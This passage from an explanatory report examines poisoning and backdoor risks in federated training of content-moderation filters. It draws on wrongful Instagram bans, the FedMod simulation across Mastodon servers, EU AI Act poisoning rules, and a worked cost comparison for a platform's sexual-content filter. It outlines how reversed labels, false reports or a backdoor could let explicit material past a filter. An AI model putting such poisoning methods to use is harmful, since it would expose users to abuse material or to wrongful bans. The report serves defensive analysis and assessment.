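The complaints about Instagram in 2025 involved heavier penalties. More than 500 people told the BBC about bans from Instagram and Facebook, and many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One of them, a former teacher from London whom the BBC calls Ryan, was banned from Instagram in May and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. Instagram apologised and restored the account at the end of July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

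It is unclear how many of the bans were mistakes. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one, although it often reversed bans that the BBC raised. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), another AI-generated entry, presents thousands of wrongful suspensions as fact, which the BBC's evidence does not establish.

The role of image recognition is also uncertain. A 21-year-old woman from Texas wondered whether a picture of herself and a friend in bikini tops had triggered her suspension, but Instagram never told her which post broke the rules. Some bans may have had nothing to do with the user's own pictures. Schneider (2025) reports in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta's July 2025 guidelines allow the company to disable an account for liking or saving abusive content.

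No evidence links any of these failures to poisoning. Ordinary errors, which a certificate does not prevent, could explain all of them. The failures do show how much harm a single wrong label can do. If the BBC's account of Ryan's appeal is right, they also show that a human reviewer can repeat the mistake.

### Easier attacks and central training

The first objection to requiring a guarantee is that few attackers may be able to poison the filter. Shejwalkar and colleagues think that realistically at most one phone in 10,000 would be hacked, although fake accounts could raise the share of malicious clients on a platform with weak checks.

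Attackers may also have easier methods, which a certificate for the training process does not stop. Someone who wants one explicit photograph to pass can alter it and see at once whether the filter accepts it, whereas a poisoner has to influence an average across many clients and then wait for the next release. Someone who wants a victim's pictures removed can file false reports from a few accounts.

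Altering one picture probably takes less effort than poisoning a filter, but a seller with 50,000 explicit videos would have to alter every one, whereas a single backdoor could let them all through until the platform retrained the filter. The platform should therefore worry most about poisoning by organised groups with a lot of material.

Central training eliminates malicious client updates. It also sacrifices less privacy for a social platform than for a phone keyboard, because users have already sent the platform the photographs they post. Federated training is easier to justify for pictures that the server never receives, such as those in encrypted messages.

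If the platform treats user reports as training labels, a group can poison even a central filter by reporting the same harmless photographs, without controlling any client. But moderators can open the reported photographs and correct the labels, which they cannot do for pictures on a phone.

### Where companies use federated training

The best-known federated systems are Google's Gboard, which predicts the next word, Apple's Siri, which recognises speech, and a system at the Chinese bank WeBank that estimates credit risk. None of them moderates images. In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in real applications of federated learning.

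Social media companies are interested in federated learning. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, offers a framework for it called FedLearner. Chen and colleagues list FedLearner as using federated averaging, with no defence against poisoning. But a company can publish such software without using it for moderation, so this is weak evidence about how TikTok trains its filters.

The same caution applies to Meta. Instagram describes AI as central to its content review, but its models could still be trained on pictures in an ordinary data centre. These examples do not show whether any large platform uses federated learning for image moderation. An assessor has to ask the operator about each label, since a company may train its keyboard model on phones and its image filter centrally.

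### Shared moderation on Mastodon

A proposal for small social networks comes closer to federated moderation. Mastodon is a microblogging service that runs on thousands of independent servers, many operated by volunteers. Each server has its own rules, but posts travel between them. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) propose FedMod, a system in which servers train moderation models together without sharing their labelled posts.

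FedMod has no central server. Each Mastodon server trains a model on its own posts, picks a few peers with similar trending hashtags, requests their models and averages the parameters. Each server repeats this every 24 hours by default.

Zia and colleagues simulated the system with 219,577 public posts from 50 servers. They tested text only, so the results are indirect evidence about images. The three tasks were to find harmful posts, posts by bots, and posts that should carry a content warning, which authors add to sensitive material such as sexual content. The score for each class is

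$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and the macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the two classes, so a model cannot do well by ignoring the rarer one. Each server used 128 labelled posts per task:

| Task | Each server alone | FedMod with two peers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Posts by bots | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Content warnings | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Sharing helped in every task, but scores were lowest on the task most like a "sexual content" label, probably because authors disagree about what needs a warning.

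Two other tests are relevant to poisoning, although neither simulated an attacker trying to hide. In the first, Zia and colleagues flipped a random quarter of every server's labels for harmful posts. FedMod did about 15% better than servers training alone on the same flawed labels, because averaging evens out random mistakes.

In the second, a quarter of the servers reversed all their labels, marking harmful posts as harmless and vice versa. The macro-F1 of the other servers fell by 8%, but they still did about 5% better than if they had trained alone. When half of the servers reversed their labels, the rest would have done better without FedMod. Averaging gives much less protection when the errors are all in the same direction.

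The 8% is also an average over servers with different peers. If honest servers chose two peers at random, only about 44% of them would have at least one peer with reversed labels, so the loss at those servers could be more than twice the average. FedMod picks peers by their public hashtags, which a malicious server could imitate. Zia and colleagues acknowledge that malicious servers might join, and plan to study reputation schemes and other ways to choose peers.

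Reversed labels need not be malicious. *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (2022), an earlier paper on these networks, uses the example of two servers, only one of which allows pornography, to show how a post can be acceptable on the server where it appears but forbidden on another that receives it. If the permissive server labels explicit posts "harmless", a stricter server that averages in its model gets a weaker filter, even though no one has attacked it. Servers should therefore agree on what a label means before they share it.

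A server could get a small certificate by keeping its own model and those of two peers separate and letting them vote. One malicious peer could not overturn a unanimous decision. With ten peers, five malicious ones could not overturn a unanimous vote of 11. The models would have to learn separately, so each would perform like the local models in the table, although voting might recover some of the loss. Each model takes up 714 megabytes, so 11 would need about 8 gigabytes, and the certificate would not hold if one attacker ran six of the peers. The vote would be more useful to administrators who choose peers they know than to those who select them by hashtag.

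### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act has a rule on poisoning, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "data poisoning", the Act's term for manipulation of the training data, and "model poisoning", its term for manipulation of pre-trained components.

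An altered client update fits neither definition well. It probably falls under the general wording about altering a system's outputs, but a client invited by the server to train may not count as an "unauthorised third party". The article also does not specify how many malicious clients a system must withstand, and it does not require a proof. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in these provisions that technical standards would have to address.

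A filter for sexual content is probably not high-risk. The most relevant image systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, are those under biometrics. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the three entries: remote identification of people, sorting people by sensitive attributes inferred from biometric data, and emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a moderation tool that scans text or pictures for illegal or inappropriate content, which falls outside the second entry because it does not categorise content on the basis of biometric data. However, a system that compares abuse images with a database of suspects' faces is high-risk.

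Scanning pictures to meet a legal duty would probably not make the platform part of law enforcement either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) conclude that an accounting firm acts on its own behalf when it looks for money laundering because the law requires it to. A platform's position seems similar. But the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) warn that the guidelines are drafts for comment, so the final version may differ.

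A platform that estimates people's ethnic origin from their faces to check whether its filter treats groups equally could accidentally create a high-risk system. The Commission lists sorting airport passengers by inferred ethnic origin as high-risk, but not sorting people by age or gender. The estimating tool could therefore fall under the Act even if the filter does not. The platform can avoid this by testing the filter on pictures of people who have stated their own ethnic origin.

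The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, which matters more to the ten hospitals than to the social platform.

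The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, 2023) proposes a way to estimate that accuracy and discusses the need for legal clarification. The choice of measure matters for poisoning because an attack that is not apparent in overall accuracy would visibly change the recall or false positive rate that a platform reports for a sensitive label.

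*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and their mitigations. NIST says that it covers federated learning and the limits of existing mitigations. A shared vocabulary is useful to an assessor, particularly because the AI Act and most research on federated learning use "model poisoning" to mean different things, so a contract or audit report should define the term.

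### A decision for one filter

The hypothetical platform has three ways to train its "sexual content" filter. It can keep the label out of federated training and learn it centrally from posted photographs. It can train on phones, limit the size of updates and test every release on separate groups of people and pictures. Or it can train on phones and release the filter only with a certificate.

The platform should first compare the three without an attacker. Suppose users post a million photographs a day, 10,000 of them sexual, and the comparison gives these invented results:

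| | Central training | Bounded updates and group tests | Certificate from 500 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Sexual photographs missed per day | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless photographs flagged per day | 19,800 | 19,800 | 29,700 |
| Remaining weakness | False reports that become labels | Features that nobody tested | More malicious clients than the certificate covers |

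The phones improve recall by two points over central training because they hold a wider variety of pictures, and the certificate lowers it by six. The platform can then estimate how often attacks would have to succeed to change the ranking. If $a$ attacks succeed in a year, each lowers recall by $L$ points, and the platform takes $T$ days to restore the filter, the average loss over the year is

$$\frac{a\,L\,T}{365}\ \text{points}$$

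An attack that cuts recall from 90% to 40% for ten days lowers the year's average recall by about 1.4 points. With one such attack a year, the filter with bounded updates is still slightly better than the central one, but with two it is worse. The certificate would have to prevent more than four such attacks a year to make up for the six points of recall it loses, even ignoring the 9,900 extra harmless photographs it flags every day.

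A smaller attack can do more harm if it lasts. A three-point fall in recall is within the loss the platform allows for a release. If nobody notices it for a year, the loss over that year is greater than the phones' two-point advantage. The platform therefore gains more from comparing each release with a fixed, trusted version than from responding faster to sudden failures.

The calculation treats all sexual photographs as equally harmful, so the platform should repeat it for the worst kinds. If a backdoor lowers recall on one kind of abusive image by 90 points for 100 days, the average loss for that kind over a year is about 25 points. A two-point advantage in ordinary recall cannot justify even a small chance of such a loss.

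Another problem is that the certificate covers only one of the platform's three attackers. With 500 groups, it can protect a prediction from the infected phones, but not from the users who mislabel pictures or from the fake accounts.

The platform could instead train only on 100,000 accounts that have passed an identity check. If it assumes that 20 of them are malicious and divides the accounts into 100 groups, a vote of 71 to 29 is enough to certify a prediction, which makes the certificate much more useful. But if 1% of the phones hold explicit pictures, each of the 100 models trains on only about ten such phones, so the platform would have to measure recall again.

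On these figures, the platform should keep the label out of federated training. It already holds the photographs, its moderators can check the labels, and a two-point gain in recall is too small to justify a risk so hard to estimate. If training on phones raised recall by ten points, the platform should use it for ordinary explicit pictures, and could still train centrally to recognize the worst kinds.

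For encrypted messages, the server has no photographs to train the filter on, so bounded updates and group tests would be the practical option instead. The platform could also reduce the harm from mistakes by having the filter only blur a picture until the recipient taps on it. A false positive would then only delay the recipient for a moment. Wrongly banning a sender for child exploitation can do the kind of damage that Ryan described, so the platform should not let the filter impose that penalty alone.

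A certificate is reasonable to require when the operator can count the clients, cannot train centrally, and loses less accuracy to the certificate than it expects to lose to attacks. Ten companies that share a filter without pooling their users' pictures might meet these conditions. They know one another, so they could credibly assume that at most one member is malicious, and each could train on millions of photographs before the vote.
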